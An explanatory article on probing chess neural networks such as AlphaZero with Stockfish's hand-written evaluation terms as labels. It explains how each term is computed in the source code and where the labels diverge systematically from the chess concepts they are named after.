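# Stockfish evaluation terms as labels for probing chess networks, and the errors they carry

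## Why chess networks are probed with Stockfish's scores

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine, a program that plays and analyses chess. For most of its history, it scored positions with a hand-written evaluation, in which programmers awarded points for material, mobility, king safety and other concepts that chess players use. Researchers now also use those scores to study neural networks. A network such as AlphaZero learns chess by playing against itself, without being given a definition of king safety. To test whether it represents king safety anyway, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict Stockfish's king-safety score from the numbers inside the network. The score serves as the probe's label, the value it is trained to predict. If the predictions are good, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the concept. That conclusion also depends on how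 well the score measures the concept, and Stockfish's developers wrote the scores to help the engine win games.

### Static evaluation and search

A static evaluation is a score that a program gives a position without looking at any further moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe Stockfish's version as a weighted sum. The program turns a position s into a list of features φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on. The developers give each feature a weight, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the score is

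v(s, w) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The features include piece values, the squares the pieces stand on, mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure and king safety. An evaluation term is one named part of the sum, such as mobility.

Scores are usually given in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. As an invented example, suppose White has an extra pawn (+100), White's pieces have more squares to move to (+25) and White's king has lost its pawn cover (−60). The static evaluation is the sum, +65, a little over half a pawn in White's favour. The real code keeps two numbers for most terms, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and averages them with weights that depend on the pieces left on the board. According to Stockfish's FAQ, recent versions now scale the final score so that an advantage of one pawn means a 50% chance of winning, regardless of the material.

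A static evaluation can badly misjudge a position. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, gives the example of the Greek gift, a well-known bishop sacrifice. Material is level and White has perhaps a little more space, so a static evaluation slightly favours White. Yet White can take the pawn on h7 with the bishop, giving check, and after the king recaptures, a knight check on g5 leads to checkmate or a gain of material. An engine finds this by searching through moves and replies, applying the static evaluation at the end of each line, and carrying the scores back on the assumption that each side picks its best move. In the matches that Silver and colleagues ran, Stockfish searched about 70 million positions a second, which is only possible if the evaluation is quick to compute.

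Stopping a line of search in the middle of an exchange would give a misleading score. If White's queen has just taken a defended rook, the material count puts White a rook ahead, although Black will take the queen on the next move. Stockfish therefore first runs a quiescence search, a short search of captures and similar forcing moves, and applies the static evaluation only once the position has settled. Silver and colleagues note that the raw score is considered accurate only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending. The developers could therefore leave out of the evaluation anything that a few moves of search would find.

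The terms that developers put into Stockfish's hand-written evaluation had to prove useful in play. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes that evaluation as a function of chess concepts that experts crafted by hand, then tested and tuned on Fishtest, the project's system for running very large numbers of engine games. Fishtest measures strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a player with a 250-point lead scores about 80% of the available points. Since version 12, Stockfish has used a small neural network, NNUE, to evaluate positions. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* page, the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo weaker than NNUE.

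### AlphaZero-style networks

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, has no evaluation terms. At its centre is a neural network that takes in a position s and puts out two things:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, v is the expected result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and θ stands for the network's parameters. The input is a stack of 8×8 grids that mark where each kind of piece stands, now and over the preceding seven half-moves, along with castling rights and a few counters. No grid marks mobility, threats or king safety.

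The parameters start out random. The program then plays against itself, and before each move it runs a tree search of 800 simulated continuations, which the network steers through its own p and v. Two records remain from every game: the proportions π in which the search visited the moves at each turn, and the final result z. Training adjusts θ to make the following quantity small:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

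The first part pulls v towards the results of the games, and the second pulls p towards the moves that the search preferred. The last part keeps the parameters from growing large. Training for chess took 700,000 steps and 44 million games. The trained program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish 8, although it searched only about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish searched about 70 million.

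AlphaZero searches far fewer positions than Stockfish, so it has to get more out of each one, which raises the question of what its network computes between the input s and the output v. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined a network that passes the position through 20 blocks of computation, each of which produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers, called activations. A programmer can inspect these activations, but they are hard to interpret because they aren't named, as Stockfish's king-safety term is. They are still of interest because AlphaZero never saw a human game, so any human chess concept among them cannot have been copied from human play.

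### Probes and r²

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that a researcher places at many points in a network at once. The probe has parameters of its own, and training it leaves the network as it was. For a numerical label the procedure is short. The researcher runs many positions through the finished network, records the activations z₁, z₂, … at one layer, and fits the weights of a sum

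ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

so that ĉ comes as close as possible to the label c. A probe of this form is linear. The test comes on positions that played no part in the fitting, and the usual measure is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the mean label. The numerator adds up the squared residuals, a residual being the difference between a label and the probe's prediction of it. The denominator adds up the squared errors of someone who answers with the mean every time. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than the mean scores 0.

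Suppose that a layer has only two activations, that the label is a mobility score in centipawns, and that fitting on other positions has produced the probe ĉ = 10z₁ − 10z₂. Four new positions give these values:

| Position | z₁ | z₂ | Label c | Prediction ĉ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −10 | −20 | +10 |
| C | 3 | 1 | +10 | +20 | −10 |
| D | 2 | 0 | +30 | +20 | +10 |

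The squared residuals add up to 400. The mean label is 0, so the squared distances from the mean add up to 900 + 100 + 100 + 900 = 2,000, and r² = 1 − 400/2,000 = 0.8. The probe separates positions where White is less mobile from those where White is more mobile, but it gives A and B the same number, and it gives C and D the same number.

A linear probe measures whether the network has rearranged information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up, so the 0.8 is not the share of the information about mobility that the layer contains. The position completely determines the mobility score, so all the information is already in the input, and no later layer can add to it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same image file as raw code. The printout contains everything in the photograph, but a person could not recognise the lion from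 it.

McGrath and colleagues kept their probes simple because a powerful probe could work out mobility from the raw positions of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about the network. But a simple probe can miss information that the network does hold. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. The reconstructions were almost perfect, so the 32 numbers must have held the facts the probes were looking for, such as whether White still had a queen. Yet a linear probe on those numbers became less accurate as training went on, while a small neural network used as a probe kept finding the information.

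Successful probing also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson probed Stockfish's NNUE for an advantage in bishop pairs and an advantage in knight pairs, and found nearly the same accuracy for both. When they retrained the network without the bishop-pair positions, its rating fell by 21.7 Elo. When they instead left out the knight-pair positions, it fell by 10.0.

### Engine terms as labels

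Alain and Bengio mostly used the image classes their networks had learned to predict as labels, so the labels came with the data. As they noted, a probe can also look for other factors, but then somebody has to supply the labels, which is a large job for a chess concept. McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 positions to fit the probe for each numerical concept and another 60,000 to tune and test it. A chess master who spent one minute on each position would need about 2,700 hours to label them for king safety, and would have to go through them all again to label them for mobility.

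An engine can do the same work without annotators and at almost no cost. It can compute its evaluation terms for practically any position, including ones no human has ever reached. The terms have names that players use, such as "mobility" and "passed pawns", so chess players can readily understand results about them. McGrath and colleagues add that engines already incorporate centuries of chess theory, at least in a simplified form that is easy to compute. The labels range from elementary facts about the pawns to an evaluation of the whole position, so researchers can test whether the harder concepts appear later in training or deeper in the network.

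Stockfish's evaluation terms are also repeatable, which is probably an underrated advantage. The same version of the code always returns the same value for the same position. If a probe for mobility scores 0.3 at one layer and 0.6 at another, on the same positions and with the same fitting procedure, the difference must come from the activations rather than the labels. Such comparisons are more reliable than the claim that a network "represents mobility", which depends on how well the code measures mobility.

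### Label error

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. Under that definition a label cannot be wrong, since mobility is whatever the mobility function returns. But the experiment is interesting for what it shows about mobility as players understand it, so Pálsson and Björnsson describe the Stockfish terms as a proxy for human-understandable knowledge. The label error is the difference between a label and the chess concept it stands for. Nobody can measure this error exactly, because players have no exact number for king safety, but in many positions it is clear whether the label is too high or too low.

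Stockfish's code produces the same difference every time it runs on a given position, so averaging repeated runs does not reduce it. Human labels, by contrast, contain some random errors. An annotator who rates king safety from 1 to 10 may give the same position a 7 one day and a 6 another, for no reason to do with chess. These errors are as likely to be too high as too low in any kind of position, so averaging many ratings largely removes them.

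An error is systematic when it depends on the kind of position. For example, when White is about to capture Black's undefended queen, the static evaluation still counts the queen as Black's material, although it gives White some credit for the threat. It can do this because, in actual play, the quiescence search would make the capture before the score mattered. As a judgement of who stands better, the label is therefore far too favourable to Black, and it errs in the same direction whenever a black queen is about to be captured. Among the positions where McGrath and colleagues found the most extreme differences between their probe's prediction and Stockfish's total score, the prediction was more favourable to White than the score in 12, and White could take Black's queen in all of them.

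King safety raises the same problem in a less obvious way. In Klein's Greek gift position, a player who says that Black's king is in danger means that the sacrifice works. The sacrifice may fail if Black has one more useful defender. A static function can count the pieces that bear on the king and the pawns that shelter it, but it does not calculate the moves that follow the sacrifice, so it may score the two positions almost alike. Labelling more positions does not help, because the function will make the same error on each new case.

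A probe can learn the systematic errors in its labels. A layer that encodes the ingredients of Stockfish's formula, such as the attacked squares around the king, may get a high r² even if the network has nothing closer to a player's idea of safety, while a network that represents safety better than the formula does may get a lower one. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity for the threats term, which combines the presence of various threats with a judgement of how much each matters. When a probe predicts that term poorly, the network may not be computing the threats, or it may be weighting them differently. They also call the choice of Stockfish 8 as ground truth arbitrary, since another engine or another version of Stockfish would have given different numbers under the same names.

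## What each evaluation term computes: the source code

McGrath and colleagues took their labels from Stockfish 8, which the Chessprogramming wiki dates to November 2016. Its source is still available in Debian's *stockfish 8-3* package. Unless noted otherwise, the formulas and constants below come from the evaluation file of Stockfish 12 (2020), which Debian also archives. Stockfish 12 still had the complete hand-written evaluation alongside the new neural network evaluation, NNUE. Its hand-written terms mostly serve the same purposes as those in Stockfish 8, but the developers changed many constants and some rules between the two versions.

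In a pair such as (22, 17), the bonus for a knight that attacks six useful squares, the first number is the middlegame value and the second is the endgame value. Both are in internal units. A pawn is worth a little over 200 units in the endgame, and Stockfish divides by that value when it prints a score.

A debugging function called trace prints a breakdown of the evaluation, which researchers can use as a source of labels. In Stockfish 12, the breakdown has thirteen rows above the total: Material, Imbalance, Pawns, Knights, Bishops, Rooks, Queens, Mobility, King safety, Threats, Passed, Space and Winnable. Most rows give a value for White, a value for Black and the difference between them.

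### Material and imbalance

The Material row adds the values of the pieces to piece-square bonuses, which depend on each piece's type and square. If a knight moves from the edge of the board to the centre, the Material row changes even without a capture. Two positions with exactly the same pieces usually have different "material" labels, so a probe can improve its r² on this label by using information about where the pieces stand.

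Piece values and square bonuses are easy to separate in principle, and a University of Vermont page reproduces a version of Stockfish's middlegame sum that gives each its own line. But the trace function prints only their total, so a researcher who wants a pure material count has to compute it from the board.

A square bonus doesn't depend on the other pieces. A white knight on e5 receives the same bonus whether Black's king is next to it or on the far side of the board. やねうら王 公式サイト's *Stockfish DD* (2015), a shogi engine website's commentary on a 2013 version of Stockfish, remarks that, unlike shogi programs, Stockfish doesn't use tables that combine a piece's square with the king's. Its author thought that adding them might make chess engines stronger, but that the slower evaluation might outweigh the benefit.

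The Imbalance row ignores squares and looks only at which pieces each side has. For White, the code computes a sum of this form:

(1/16) Σᵢ nᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ nⱼ + bᵢⱼ mⱼ)

Here nᵢ is the number of White's pieces of kind i, mⱼ is the number of Black's pieces of kind j, and a and b are tables of tuned weights. The code treats the bishop pair as a separate kind of piece. It computes the same sum for Black and subtracts it from White's. Because the counts are multiplied together, a knight's value can rise or fall with the number of pawns on the board, which a fixed value per piece cannot express. A player would count most of this as material too, so the ordinary concept of material is split between the two rows.

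### Pawn structure

Stockfish scores pawn structure in a separate file. In the 2022 copy, Hugging Face's *nlproject / src /pawns.cpp*, the code goes through the pawns one at a time and applies the first of these rules that fits:

- If another pawn of the same colour defends the pawn or stands beside it, the pawn is connected and earns a bonus.
- If there are no pawns of its own colour on the neighbouring files, it is isolated and pays a penalty.
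- If it is backward, it pays a different penalty.

The bonus for a connected pawn on rank r is

v = Connected[r] × (2 + phalanx − opposed) + 22 × supporters

where Connected is a table of bonuses by rank, phalanx is 1 if a friendly pawn stands beside it, opposed is 1 if an enemy pawn stands in front of it on the same file, and supporters is the number of pawns that defend it. The middlegame value is v and the endgame value is v(r − 2)/4. The code numbers the ranks from 0, so a pawn on its starting square has r = 1. Two pawns side by side on their starting squares therefore have a negative endgame value for being connected, and on the third rank they get nothing.

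The penalties are larger in the endgame than in the middlegame. Stockfish's 2022 code subtracts 1 unit in the middlegame and 20 in the endgame for an isolated pawn, (6, 19) for a backward pawn and (11, 51) for a doubled pawn, which is one with a friendly pawn directly behind it. One unit is well under a hundredth of a pawn. The penalty for an isolated pawn is larger if no enemy pawn stands in front of it, since rooks can then attack it along the file. The main penalty for a doubled pawn applies only if no other pawn defends it. A network could therefore count isolated and doubled pawns perfectly and still predict the Pawns row poorly.

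A programmer has to make several decisions to turn the concept of a backward pawn into a function. Chessprogramming wiki's *Backward Pawn* gives the usual definition, in which the pawn's own side can no longer defend it with another pawn and an enemy pawn controls the unprotected square in front of it. Chessprogramming wiki's *Backward Pawns (Bitboards)* calls this definition ambiguous, for example about whether an isolated pawn can also be backward. Stockfish's code tests for isolation first, so it never counts an isolated pawn as backward. The code can also count a pawn as backward when an enemy pawn blocks its path but no enemy pawn controls the square in front of it.

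The chain bonus is another term whose name doesn't match what it computes. Players call a diagonal row of pawns a chain, and the rearmost pawn, which holds up the others, its base. On a programmers' forum, de Groot noted in *Passed Pawns (endgame)* that the Stockfish of the time gave the bonus to every pawn in the chain except the base. He thought this was defensible because the base is a weak spot, but he regretted that the code gave no value to defending it. The 2022 formula has the same feature, since the base pawn has no supporter and often no neighbour beside it.

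### Knights, bishops, rooks and queens

Piece values are in Material, not in the rows named after the pieces. The Knights row in Debian's copy of Stockfish 12 awards (56, 34) for an outpost, an advanced square that a friendly pawn protects and enemy pawns cannot attack, and (18, 3) for a knight directly behind a pawn. It subtracts (8, 9) for each square of distance between the knight and its own king, a penalty that a player would probably call king safety. The Bishops row also mixes different kinds of terms. It penalises pawns on the bishop's own colour of square and awards (24, 0) for a bishop that aims at the area around the enemy king while other pieces are in the way.

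A rook adds (48, 27) on an open file, which has no pawns, and (19, 7) on a file with only enemy pawns. The row subtracts (55, 13) if neither bonus applies, the rook's mobility count is three or less, and the rook is shut in beside its own king. This penalty doubles if the king can no longer castle. The rook's low mobility also lowers the Mobility row, so it affects two labels.

The Queens row contains one rule. A queen loses (56, 15) if an enemy rook or bishop would attack it once the single piece between them moved away. For a side with one queen, this label is either 0 or the penalty, and it measures nothing else about the queen's placement.

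### Mobility

In chess, mobility usually means the number of moves available to a side. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Eliot Slater studied 350 tournament games in which material was still level after move 20 and found that the more mobile player tended to win. Programs often score mobility piece by piece instead of counting legal moves, according to the same wiki. Stockfish's mobility term differs from a count of legal moves in several ways.

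For each knight, bishop, rook and queen, the code takes the squares that the piece attacks and keeps those inside a mobility area. For White, this area leaves out:

- squares that Black's pawns attack
- the squares of White's own king and queen
- White's pawns that are blocked or still on the second or third rank
- pieces that alone shield White's king from a rook, bishop or queen.

Squares occupied by White's other pieces still count, so a knight gets credit for attacking a square occupied by a White rook, although it cannot move there. The code also ignores queens that block bishops or rooks, and rooks that block other rooks of the same colour. King and pawn moves do not count.

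Suppose that White has a knight on f3, a king on g1, a rook on e1 and a pawn on h2. Black has pawns on d6, e5 and h6, and no piece is pinned. The knight attacks eight squares:

| Square | What matters there | Legal move? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d2 | Empty | Yes | Yes |
| h4 | Empty | Yes | Yes |
| e1 | White's rook | No | Yes |
| g1 | White's king | No | No |
| h2 | White's pawn on its second rank | No | No |
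| d4 | Black's e5 pawn attacks it | Yes | No |
| e5 | Black's pawn, which the d6 pawn defends | Yes | No |
| g5 | Black's h6 pawn attacks it | Yes | No |

The knight has five legal moves, but the code counts three squares, and one of the three is not a legal move. The program then looks up the count in the knight's table:

| Squares counted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
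| Middlegame value | −62 | −53 | −12 | −4 | 3 | 13 | 22 | 28 | 33 |
| Endgame value | −81 | −56 | −31 | −16 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 20 | 25 |

With three squares counted, the knight contributes (−4, −16) to White's mobility. If Black's h-pawn were still on h7, g5 would count too and the knight would contribute (3, 5), although it would have the same number of legal moves.

The table is also far from linear, since the second available square adds 41 units in the middlegame and the eighth adds 5. A linear probe on the exact number of squares available to each knight would therefore make errors, even though those counts contain all the information needed for the label. Each piece type has its own table because each can attack a different maximum number of squares. NCM, a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, records a 2013 change that cut the tables to 9 entries for knights, 14 for bishops,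 15 for rooks and 28 for queens, and Stockfish 12 still uses those lengths.

A pinned knight always gets the lowest value, (−62, −81). The code allows a pinned piece only the squares on the line between it and its king, and a knight can never jump to one of those. The pin also raises the danger count in the king-safety term.

### King safety

King safety is the most elaborate term. It starts with a pawn shelter score, computed in Stockfish's pawn source file, that rewards pawns in front of the king and penalizes enemy pawns advancing on it. If the king may still castle, the code also scores the shelter on its castled square and keeps the better result. A king on e1 can therefore get credit for shelter it doesn't have yet. The endgame value also falls as the king moves away from its nearest pawn, so the "king safety" label includes some king activity.

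The code then adds up a danger count for the attack. It marks out a king ring, roughly the 3×3 block of squares around the king, moved inwards if the king stands on the edge of the board. It excludes squares that two of the defender's pawns protect. Enemy knights that attack the ring have a weight of 81, bishops 52, rooks 44 and queens 10. Although a queen's attack on the king is usually the most feared, its weight is the smallest because other parts of the formula also account for queens.

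Most of the danger usually comes from safe checks. A safe check is a square from which an enemy piece could check the king on the next move, where the defender either cannot capture it or has only a weak defence against two attackers. One safe check adds the following, and the larger figure applies if that kind of piece has more than one:

| Checking piece | One safe check | Several |
|---|---|---|
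| Knight | 792 | 1,283 |
| Bishop | 645 | 967 |
| Rook | 1,084 | 1,897 |
| Queen | 772 | 1,119 |

The whole danger count is

danger = safe checks + A × W + 185w + 148u + 98p + 69a + 3F²/8 + (M₁ − M₂) − 873q − 100n − 6S/8 − 4D + 37

The first group of symbols describes the attack. A is the number of attackers, W is the sum of their weights, w is the number of weakly defended squares in the ring, u is the number of squares from which an unsafe check is possible, p is the number of pieces that shield the king from a rook, bishop or queen, and a is the number of attacks on squares next to the king. F is the number of squares that the attacker controls on the king's side of the board, with a square counted twice if two pieces attack it. M₁ and M₂ are the middlegame mobility scores of the attacker and the defender.

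The remaining variables mostly reduce the danger. The number q is 1 if the attacker has no queen, and n is 1 if one of the defender's knights protects a square next to the king. S is the middlegame shelter score, and D is the number of squares the defender controls on the king's side.

As a worked case, take White's king on g1, queen on h5, knight on g5 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, against Black's king on g8, queen on c7, rook on f8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Assume that Black's pawn shelter scores 160 in the middlegame. Everything else follows from the board:

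| Contribution to the danger to Black's king | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Safe queen check on h7 | | +772 |
| Queen and knight attack the ring | 2 × (10 + 81) | +182 |
| One weak square, h7 | 1 × 185 | +185 |
| Both pieces attack f7 and h7 | 4 × 69 | +276 |
| White's control of the king's side | 3 × 11² / 8 | +45 |
| White's mobility minus Black's | 66 − 90 | −24 |
| Shelter | 6 × 160 / 8 | −120 |
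| Black's control of the king's side | 4 × 14 | −56 |
| Constant | | +37 |
| **Danger** | | **1,297** |

Stockfish 12 ignores a danger count of 100 or less. Above that, it subtracts danger²/4,096 from the middlegame value and danger/16 from the endgame value, rounding down. Here the penalty is 410 in the middlegame, about two pawns, and 81 in the endgame, less than half a pawn. The term also subtracts 8 units for each of the 11 points of White's control of the king's side. Black's king safety in the middlegame is then 160 − 410 − 88 = −338.

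Squaring makes each item's effect depend on the others. Without the 772 points for the safe check, the danger would be 525 and the penalty (67, 32). The safe check makes up about 60% of the danger but accounts for 343 of the 410 units in the middlegame penalty. The same check against an otherwise secure king would add far less to the penalty. A linear probe cannot reproduce such a product from activations that encode the items separately, so it can succeed only if the network has combined them in a similar way or if a linear approximation is good enough over the test positions.

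The king-safety formula does not include whose move it is, so the term has the same value in this position whether White or Black is to move. White to move can checkmate by taking on h7 with the queen, but Black to move can stop the mate by playing the h-pawn to h6. During a game, the quiescence search would find the mating capture.

Several inputs to the king safety term belong to other concepts. The shelter enters twice, once directly and once through the danger count. Mobility enters too, so a rook on the far side of the board that gains a few squares slightly changes the safety of the enemy king. A probe's success at predicting mobility is therefore not fully independent of its success at predicting king safety.

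### Threats

The Threats row adds a bonus for attacks on enemy pieces, which depends on the attacker, the target and how well the target is defended. A target counts as strongly protected if a pawn defends it, or if the defender covers its square twice and the attacker doesn't. A knight or bishop attack on any piece other than a pawn earns a bonus even if the target is strongly protected. A rook attack counts only if the target is not strongly protected.

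| Target | Attack by a knight or bishop | Attack by a rook |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | (5, 32) | (3, 44) |
| Knight | (55, 41) | (37, 68) |
| Bishop | (77, 56) | (42, 60) |
| Rook | (89, 119) | (0, 39) |
| Queen | (79, 162) | (58, 43) |

A safe pawn that attacks a piece earns the largest bonus, (173, 94), and one that could do so after moving forward earns (48, 39). Each hanging piece adds (69, 36). A piece counts as hanging if it is under attack and has no defender, and some defended pieces that the enemy attacks twice also count.

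These figures show how large the error with undefended queens is. If a white bishop attacks Black's undefended queen, White gets (79, 162) for the attack and (69, 36) for the hanging piece, a total of (148, 198). That is less than a pawn, while the Material row still counts Black's queen at more than 2,500 units. White gets the same bonus whether White is about to take the queen or Black is about to move it away.

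Part of the Threats row measures what a player would call restricting the opponent's mobility, which has little to do with threats in the usual sense. The code awards (7, 7) for every square that both sides attack and that the opponent doesn't strongly protect, because enemy pieces cannot move there freely. Ten such squares add 70 units in the middlegame, about as much as the bonus for a hanging piece, so a position where no piece is attacked can still have a sizeable Threats score.

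### Passed pawns

A passed pawn is one that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to promotion. The Passed row also includes candidates, pawns that aren't yet passed but could become so with the help of their neighbours. The basic bonus depends on the rank:

| Rank | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | (9, 28) | (15, 31) | (17, 39) | (64, 70) | (171, 177) | (277, 260) |

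From the fourth rank onwards, the code adjusts the bonus for what lies ahead. It computes a weight w = 5r − 13, again numbering ranks from 0, and multiplies it by a number k that depends on how freely the pawn can advance. A white pawn on e6 has w = 12. The code also subtracts 11 units in the middlegame for each file between the pawn and the edge of the board, which makes 33 for the e-file. If e7 is empty, White doesn't defend it and no rook or queen stands behind the pawn, the middlegame value comes out as follows:

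| What Black attacks | k | Middlegame value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ahead of the pawn on the d-, e- or f-file | 35 | 558 |
| Squares beside the pawn's path, but not e7 or e8 | 20 | 378 |
| e8 but not e7 | 9 | 246 |
| e7 | 0 | 138 |

The same pawn is worth four times as much in the first case as in the last. The endgame value also depends on the kings' positions. If Black's king is five squares from e7 instead of one, White's endgame value rises by 228 units, more than the value of a pawn. The label is closer to a measure of how likely the pawn is to promote than to a count of passed pawns, and the basic rank bonus is often the smaller part of it.

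The pawn-structure code records which pawns are passed, but their bonuses for being passed are counted under Passed. The same code gives connected pawns a bonus under Pawns, so a passed pawn with another pawn beside it contributes to both terms.

### Space

For White, the Space row looks at twelve squares, those on the c-, d-, e- and f-files from the second rank to the fourth. It counts the ones that White's own pawns don't occupy and Black's pawns don't attack. A square counts twice if it is also no more than three squares behind a white pawn and no black piece attacks it. Calling this count B, the value is

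B × (N − 3 + L)² / 16

where N is the number of White's pieces and pawns, including the king, and L is the number of blocked pawns, up to nine. The row has no endgame value.

In the starting position, White has eight safe squares and none that count twice, so the value is 8 × 13²/16 = 84, rounded down. If each side had only twelve pieces and pawns left and the same count of squares, the value would be 8 × 9²/16 = 40, also rounded down. This fits the idea that room to manoeuvre matters more when many pieces need it, but it means the label depends on the number of pieces as well as the space. The label also leaves out territory on the wings or beyond the fourth rank, which players would count as space.

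### Winnable and the final score

The Winnable row isn't a feature of either side's position. It adjusts the total for how easily the side that is ahead could win, starting from this sum:

9 × passed pawns + 12 × pawns + 9 × outflanking + 21 if there are pawns on both sides of the board + 24 if a king has crossed the middle + 51 if only kings and pawns remain − 43 if the position looks almost unwinnable − 110

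Outflanking is the distance between the kings in files minus their distance in ranks. In the middlegame, the Winnable adjustment can only reduce the leading side's advantage. In the endgame, it can increase or reduce that advantage but cannot put the other side ahead. The Winnable row also includes the effect of the scale factor, which shrinks the endgame part of the total in drawish positions. Passed pawns affect the total through the Pawns, Passed and Winnable rows.

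The rows do not add up exactly to the engine's final score because the code rounds the blended value to a multiple of 16 units and adds a small bonus for the side to move, which no row includes. During a game, the code may also add contempt, an adjustment that makes the engine more likely or less likely to accept a draw, but the trace function sets contempt to zero.

Researchers who use the total as a label have to choose the right line of the printout. Stockfish 12 prints a "Classical evaluation", computed from the hand-written terms, and a "Final evaluation", which reduces the score as moves pass without a capture or pawn move. When NNUE is on, the final evaluation comes from the neural network, unless the material imbalance is large enough that the engine uses the hand-written code instead.

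### When the code skips a term

Stockfish saves time by leaving out terms that are unlikely to affect its choice of move. The trace function sets every row to zero before it runs the evaluation, and the evaluation fills in only the rows it computes. A skipped term therefore looks the same as a balanced one:

| Condition in Stockfish 12 | What the code skips | What the printout shows |
|---|---|---|
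| The side to move is in check | Everything | A message instead of a table |
| A special rule exists for the remaining pieces | All terms | 0.00 in every row |
| One side is far ahead on material, imbalance and pawns | All piece rows, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space | 0.00 in those rows |
| One side is far ahead after king safety and passed pawns | Threats and space | 0.00 in those rows |
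| Few pieces are left | Space | 0.00 for space |

The special rules cover certain endgames, such as king and pawn against king, for which the developers wrote a separate function. The evaluation returns that function's result immediately, so every row of the table shows zero, even Material, although the classical evaluation printed below it can be heavily in White's favour.

The exits for lopsided positions depend on the average of the middlegame and endgame values of the score so far. The first applies if this average exceeds 1,400 + m/64 (roughly seven or eight pawns) in either direction, where m is the total value of all pieces other than pawns. The second uses 1,300 + m/64. Softpedia's *What's new in Stockfish Chess Engine 19062709 Development* (2019) dates to June 2019 the change that made the limit depend on remaining material, so Stockfish 8 did not have the rule in this form.

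Ordinary games reach the seven-pawn limit during queen exchanges. If White has just taken Black's queen without giving check, and Black is about to take White's queen in return, White is briefly a queen ahead. That is enough to trigger the first exit, so the printout shows 0.00 for mobility, king safety and threats. Once Black takes the queen, the same rows contain ordinary values again. A random sample of game positions will include some from the middle of a queen exchange, and a mobility probe must predict zero for them to be marked correct, however active the pieces are.

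The same exchange also sets the Space row to exactly zero, where it stays unless a pawn promotes. The code computes space only if m is at least 12,222 units, and according to its comment, exchanging both queens, or six knights and bishops, is enough to bring m below that. The label drops to zero even if White's central squares are just as safe as before.

A researcher can detect many skipped terms by checking the separate columns for White and Black. If mobility is 35 units for both sides, the difference is a real zero. If both columns show 0.00, the code has almost certainly skipped the term, because the table entries would rarely sum to zero for both sides at once. The difference column, which is the natural choice for a label, shows zero in both cases. For threats, two zeros can still be ambiguous, because a quiet position can have no threats on either side.

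## How middlegame and endgame values are blended

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation adds up the middlegame values and the endgame values separately, then takes a weighted average of the two totals, with weights that depend on the pieces left on the board. Programmers call this tapered evaluation.

Blending is meant to prevent sudden jumps in the score between the middlegame and the endgame, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Tapered Eval*. Suppose a program instead switched from the middlegame total to the endgame total once a certain amount of material had gone. If the totals were +50 and +150 centipawns, an exchange that crossed the boundary would raise White's score by a whole pawn. The engine would therefore favor the exchange as White and avoid it as Black, even if it changed little else. According to the wiki, Hans Berliner mentioned blending as early as 1979, but it became popular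 much later, with the release of the engine Fruit.

### Game phase

Stockfish computes the blended total as

v = φ × M + (1 − φ) × s × E

where M is the middlegame total, E is the endgame total, φ is the game phase and s is the scale factor. The phase runs from 1, when only the middlegame total counts, down to 0, when only the endgame total does. The scale factor is 1 in most positions.

Fruit calculates the phase by adding up points for the pieces on the board. In *root/src/material.cpp*, each knight or bishop is worth 1 point, each rook 2, each queen 4 and pawns none, which makes 24 points at the start of a game. Exchanging queens removes 8 of them, a third of the total.

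Stockfish uses piece values instead of points. Stockfish's 2022 code adds up the values of both sides' pieces other than pawns, m, and compares the sum with two limits:

φ = (m − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The phase stays at 1 above the upper limit and at 0 below the lower limit. The forum thread *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit ?* gives these limits as 15,258 and 3,915 units. In the 2013 version reproduced in YaneuraOu's *stockfish dd materialendgameetc* (2015), they were 15,581 and 3,998. Stockfish 8 probably computed the phase in much the same way, since Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20170715-0528* (2017) records that the developers later moved the calculation to another file without changing its results.

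With Stockfish 12's piece values, m is 16,604 in the starting position. The phase therefore stays at 1 after the first capture of a knight or bishop and starts to fall after the second. If only the queens have been exchanged, the phase is 0.66. When each side has only a rook and pawns left, it is 0.

The phase measures material rather than how far the game has progressed. It can still be 1 at move 30 of a closed game, or 0.66 at move 6 if the queens have been traded. In the thread *is phase a good indicator of game progress?*, one programmer asked whether anyone had tested how well the calculation tracks a game's progress. Another replied with a different method, a lookup table that converts material into a weight.

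### The scale factor

Some advantages are hard to convert into a win, and the scale factor shrinks the endgame total to reflect this. In a 2019 Stockfish source file, Costalba, Kiiski and colleagues give the example of rook and bishop against rook, where the code divides the score by four, leaving an advantage of less than a pawn. For a few combinations of pieces, a separate function checks the position itself. With a bishop and pawn against a lone king, for instance, it checks whether the pawn is on the edge of the board and the bishop cannot control its promotion square.

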